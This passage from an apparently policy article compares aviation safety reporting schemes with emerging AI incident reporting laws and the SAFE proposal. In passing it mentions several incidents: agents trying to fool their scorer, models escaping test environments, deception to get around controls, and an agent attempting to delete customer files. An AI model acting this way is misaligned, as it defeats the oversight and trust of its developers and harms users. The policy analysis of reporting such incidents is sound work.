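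A pilot can be denied this immunity even when the conduct was not deliberate. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, from a law firm, describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, agreed that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the pilot did not qualify.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026. It generally receives over 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February. In its early days it averaged about 400 a month, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*.

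NASA warns that these figures can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report it. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports and controllers filed 266. This gap doesn't measure the difference in how many mistakes each group made, especially since controllers also have their own reporting programme. Reports could increase because of more hazards, more flights or greater trust in the scheme.

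The reports are more useful for finding hazards. NASA sent 36 alerts in February 2026, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. It also publishes a searchable database and a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*. NASA, assessing its own scheme, says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans idle talk at critical stages of a flight. The crew of Delta 1141 later broke that rule. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

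### What happened when Denmark protected its controllers

ASRS has offered protection from the start, so its figures can't show how much difference the protection makes. Denmark introduced protection much later, so its figures from before and after the change can be compared.

According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television in 2000 that fear of punishment stopped controllers from reporting that they had let two aircraft get too close, particularly when they were partly at fault. The following year, Parliament passed a law that required controllers to report and protected them if they did.

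Danish pilots, controllers and aircraft mechanics can now be fined for not reporting an incident. If they report it within 72 hours, they are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence, and freedom-of-information law does not apply to the reports. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is immune only if the controller reports it too, so each has a reason to report rather than hope the other stays silent.

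At Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, supervisors put the reports in a locked compartment that only the investigators can open. The investigators may give management a reporter's name only in cases of diminished competence, gross negligence or substance abuse. Naviair can still retrain controllers or take them off duty for safety reasons, but not as punishment.

Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of Denmark's confidential reporting system, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of airlines, unions and regulators. These totals exaggerate the change, because the new system also collected reports of equipment failures and minor deviations from procedure. Reports of aircraft getting too close roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. Reports of operational problems, which pilots had also filed under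 the old system, rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

Protection and the new duty began together, so these figures don't show how much effect each had. Naviair also held briefings for its controllers and let them report electronically. There is better evidence from the Netherlands that fear of prosecution discourages reporting. In 1998 a Delta plane abandoned its takeoff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was crossing the runway under tow. Prosecutors brought a case against three controllers, who were found partly to blame but not punished. The aviation journalist Moxon wrote that reports from Dutch controllers then fell by half.

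*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes the same pattern elsewhere. Reports drop sharply or stop when a court case threatens to expose the people who made them. Together, the Danish and Dutch cases are good evidence that individuals report more when they feel safe, but much weaker evidence about companies.

Denmark kept the reports secret, but the public could still learn about the problems. The authorities publish anonymized statistics from the reports, and by 2003 they were also publishing what they had done in response. The reports had revealed, for example, many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway.

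### The EU's duty to report

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) also requires people to report and protects those who do. Pilots, controllers, engineers and ground staff have 72 hours to report anything that poses a significant risk to aviation safety, usually to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to pass the details to the authorities.

National authorities may not record anyone's name or address in their databases, or use the reports to assign blame. They generally may not take action over an unintentional breach that they know about only from a report, though national criminal law can override this. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and it does not prevent victims from suing.

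Each country must publish a safety review at least once a year, with anonymised information about the reports, the trends and the authorities' response. It may also publish anonymised versions of individual reports.

The regulation defines a "reporter" as a natural person rather than a company. An airline must pass on what its staff report, but the protection from punishment applies to the staff. However, anonymisation can remove the airline's name if the name might reveal who filed the report, so the public may be unable to tell which airline had the problem.

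The European Commission reviewed the regulation in *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020) and found that reporting had increased and that the accident rate had fallen from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights. But it could not determine how much the regulation had contributed, because other safety measures were operating at the same time. It also identified 11 countries that had not set up a body to enforce the protections. In small organisations, colleagues could still work out from the circumstances who was involved in an incident.

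That last problem would be worse for AI because only a few companies build the most capable models. A report of an agent escaping from a particular kind of test might identify the developer even if it didn't name the company.

### What the AI schemes require

AI reporting rules are much newer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI. China requires companies to report illegal content to the government and give users a way to report problems. California passed its own law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December.

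The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. Until then, Article 73 will have little practical effect. The EU's separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" does not depend on those dates.

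California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026, which brought it closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The fourth scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is only a proposal. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, invited comments on a draft in August 2026 in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Contributors to the draft included Cisco, NVIDIA, Red Hat, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. The announcement cites ASRS as an example.

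| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | How soon | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | National authorities | No requirement to publish individual reports |
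| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | Deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, catastrophic harm, some deception by models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027; the reports are exempt from public-records requests |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Incidents similar to those in California's law | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports from the office |
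| SAFE draft | Organisations that take part | AI security incidents and near misses | "Timely" notice to affected organisations | An independently governed exchange | Guidance and, where appropriate, tests and detection rules |

A developer could have to report one serious incident to three governments under different definitions and deadlines. Requirements can also multiply within one country. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 US agencies. They describe a simpler arrangement for oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies, in which companies report to a single national centre that alerts the right agencies.

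### Comparing them with ASRS

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven points, and on those points the AI laws have little in common with the scheme that pilots use.

| | ASRS | EU, California and New York laws | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly accountability | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Individuals to NASA | Companies to government | Organisations to an exchange |
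| Type of incident | Safety | Safety, and in the EU also rights | Mainly security |
| How far the risk developed | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm | Incidents and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Confidential, then de-identified | Authority knows the company | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Alerts, research and a public database | Government oversight, with public summaries in the two states | Analysis, notice to those affected and shared guidance |

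According to Wei and Heim, few reporting systems try to achieve both learning and accountability, because the two often need opposite rules. A company may not volunteer an embarrassing mistake to an agency that could fine it. But a system that promises never to punish anyone can do little to stop a company from repeating a dangerous mistake. They suggest that governments may need two separate systems.

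Many near misses fall outside the reporting requirements of the AI laws. The main kind that California requires developers to report is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so the duty to report it would probably depend on whether the agents' attempts to fool their scorer met that definition.

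### Why near misses might need secrecy

In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI is like medicine in this respect, a law that covers only deaths and serious damage will miss most of the warnings.

The people best placed to report near misses usually work for the company involved. Outsiders may not know that an agent tried to delete a customer's files and failed because it lacked permission. A company that reports this gives its competitors an advantage and may help a future plaintiff show that it knew about the danger. Because there is no victim to complain, the company can avoid both by saying nothing.

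Some evidence suggests that legal protection would increase reporting. In a survey of healthcare workers, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. But physicians' predictions of their own behavior are weaker evidence than a change in the number of reports, and they answered as individuals, not on behalf of organizations.

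The evidence on companies is less encouraging. NASA also runs a scheme for US railways, modelled on ASRS and with a similar promise of confidentiality. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality alone wasn't enough to attract most companies.

AI companies could be even harder to recruit. They compete fiercely and already withhold details of their models and training data that may be needed to understand a failure. The FAA developed some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in AI. Wei and Heim also fear that a close relationship between AI companies and a government agency could make the agency too sympathetic to the companies.

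### Why a company is different from a pilot

Pilots can report mistakes in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Radar, flight recorders and the controller's account may show much the same thing, and neither the pilot nor NASA can keep investigators from seeing that evidence. When an AI agent fails, however, the developer may hold the only logs, and its report may be the only account outsiders ever see.

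In a comment on Accascina's article at CircleID, Justin Philip Flores made a similar argument against extending immunity to AI companies. Flores wrote that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without waiting for a report, but an AI oversight body that relies on companies to volunteer evidence can't see failures for itself. Flores thought lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies immunity after recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, and complained that the public knew nothing until the companies chose to speak. That was not quite true of the July attack, because the victim published first, but a developer whose agent never reached another company's servers could have kept quiet.

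Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. That would be a modest benefit, and only if companies recorded their awkward failures as well as the harmless ones.

Companies' lawyers can also exploit any ambiguity in reporting rules. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that denied having defects and gave NHTSA confusing answers. One later recalled cars for the fault NHTSA had identified. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Kesari found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole.

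That research also supports requiring companies to report to an authority that can punish them. Where companies had to report breaches to the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent, possibly because companies improved their security. A confidential scheme without penalties would not have put the same pressure on them.

ASRS is a poor argument for giving companies immunity because it protects individuals, does not cover accidents or deliberate violations, and does not stop the FAA from using evidence it finds elsewhere. An equivalent rule for AI would protect an engineer who reports that a safeguard failed, including from retaliation by their employer. It would not protect the company once someone had been harmed, and courts and regulators could still obtain the company's logs.

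The case for giving companies some protection is stronger for near misses. A rule could bar plaintiffs from using a company's confidential report in court but still let them demand the underlying logs. The company would lose less by reporting, and victims would keep the evidence they could have obtained without the report. Victims would still need a way to learn that the logs existed, as the Benavides case showed.

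### Who decides what becomes public

Accascina proposes a compromise of "reports confidential, lessons public". ASRS works this way. Pilots need to know that one radio call can block the crucial words of another, but not who misheard the instruction. The AI equivalent might be a warning that agents can use a particular kind of software to reach the internet, without the name of the company that discovered this.

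Some lessons could not be published immediately, such as those about unfixed security flaws, and others could expose real trade secrets. Accascina wants exceptions for these cases to be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe.

Existing schemes differ in who decides what to disclose. NASA's analysts choose which reports go into the public database, and they have no stake in any airline's reputation. Danish law specifies when investigators may reveal a name. California's Office of Emergency Services will write yearly summaries, but it must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. If the office accepts companies' trade secret claims as readily as NHTSA accepted Tesla's, the summaries may contain little that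 an engineer could use.

Under SAFE, the decision could fall to the industry. In its announcement, the Linux Foundation promises independent governance and says that no single vendor or part of the industry should control the findings. But according to Accascina, the draft builds the exchange around participating organisations, admits governments and standards bodies only as "non-controlling observers", and includes no public institution comparable to NASA. Competing companies might prevent one another from hiding failures, but they could all benefit from keeping quiet about a weakness they share.

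Accascina wants public bodies such as the OECD to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, without giving them a veto or access to the confidential reports. This would help people outside the participating companies learn from the scheme, but they still could not check whether the companies had withheld something important, because that requires reading the original reports. A public agency with no power to punish companies could have access to those reports and the final say on exceptions, subject to court review.
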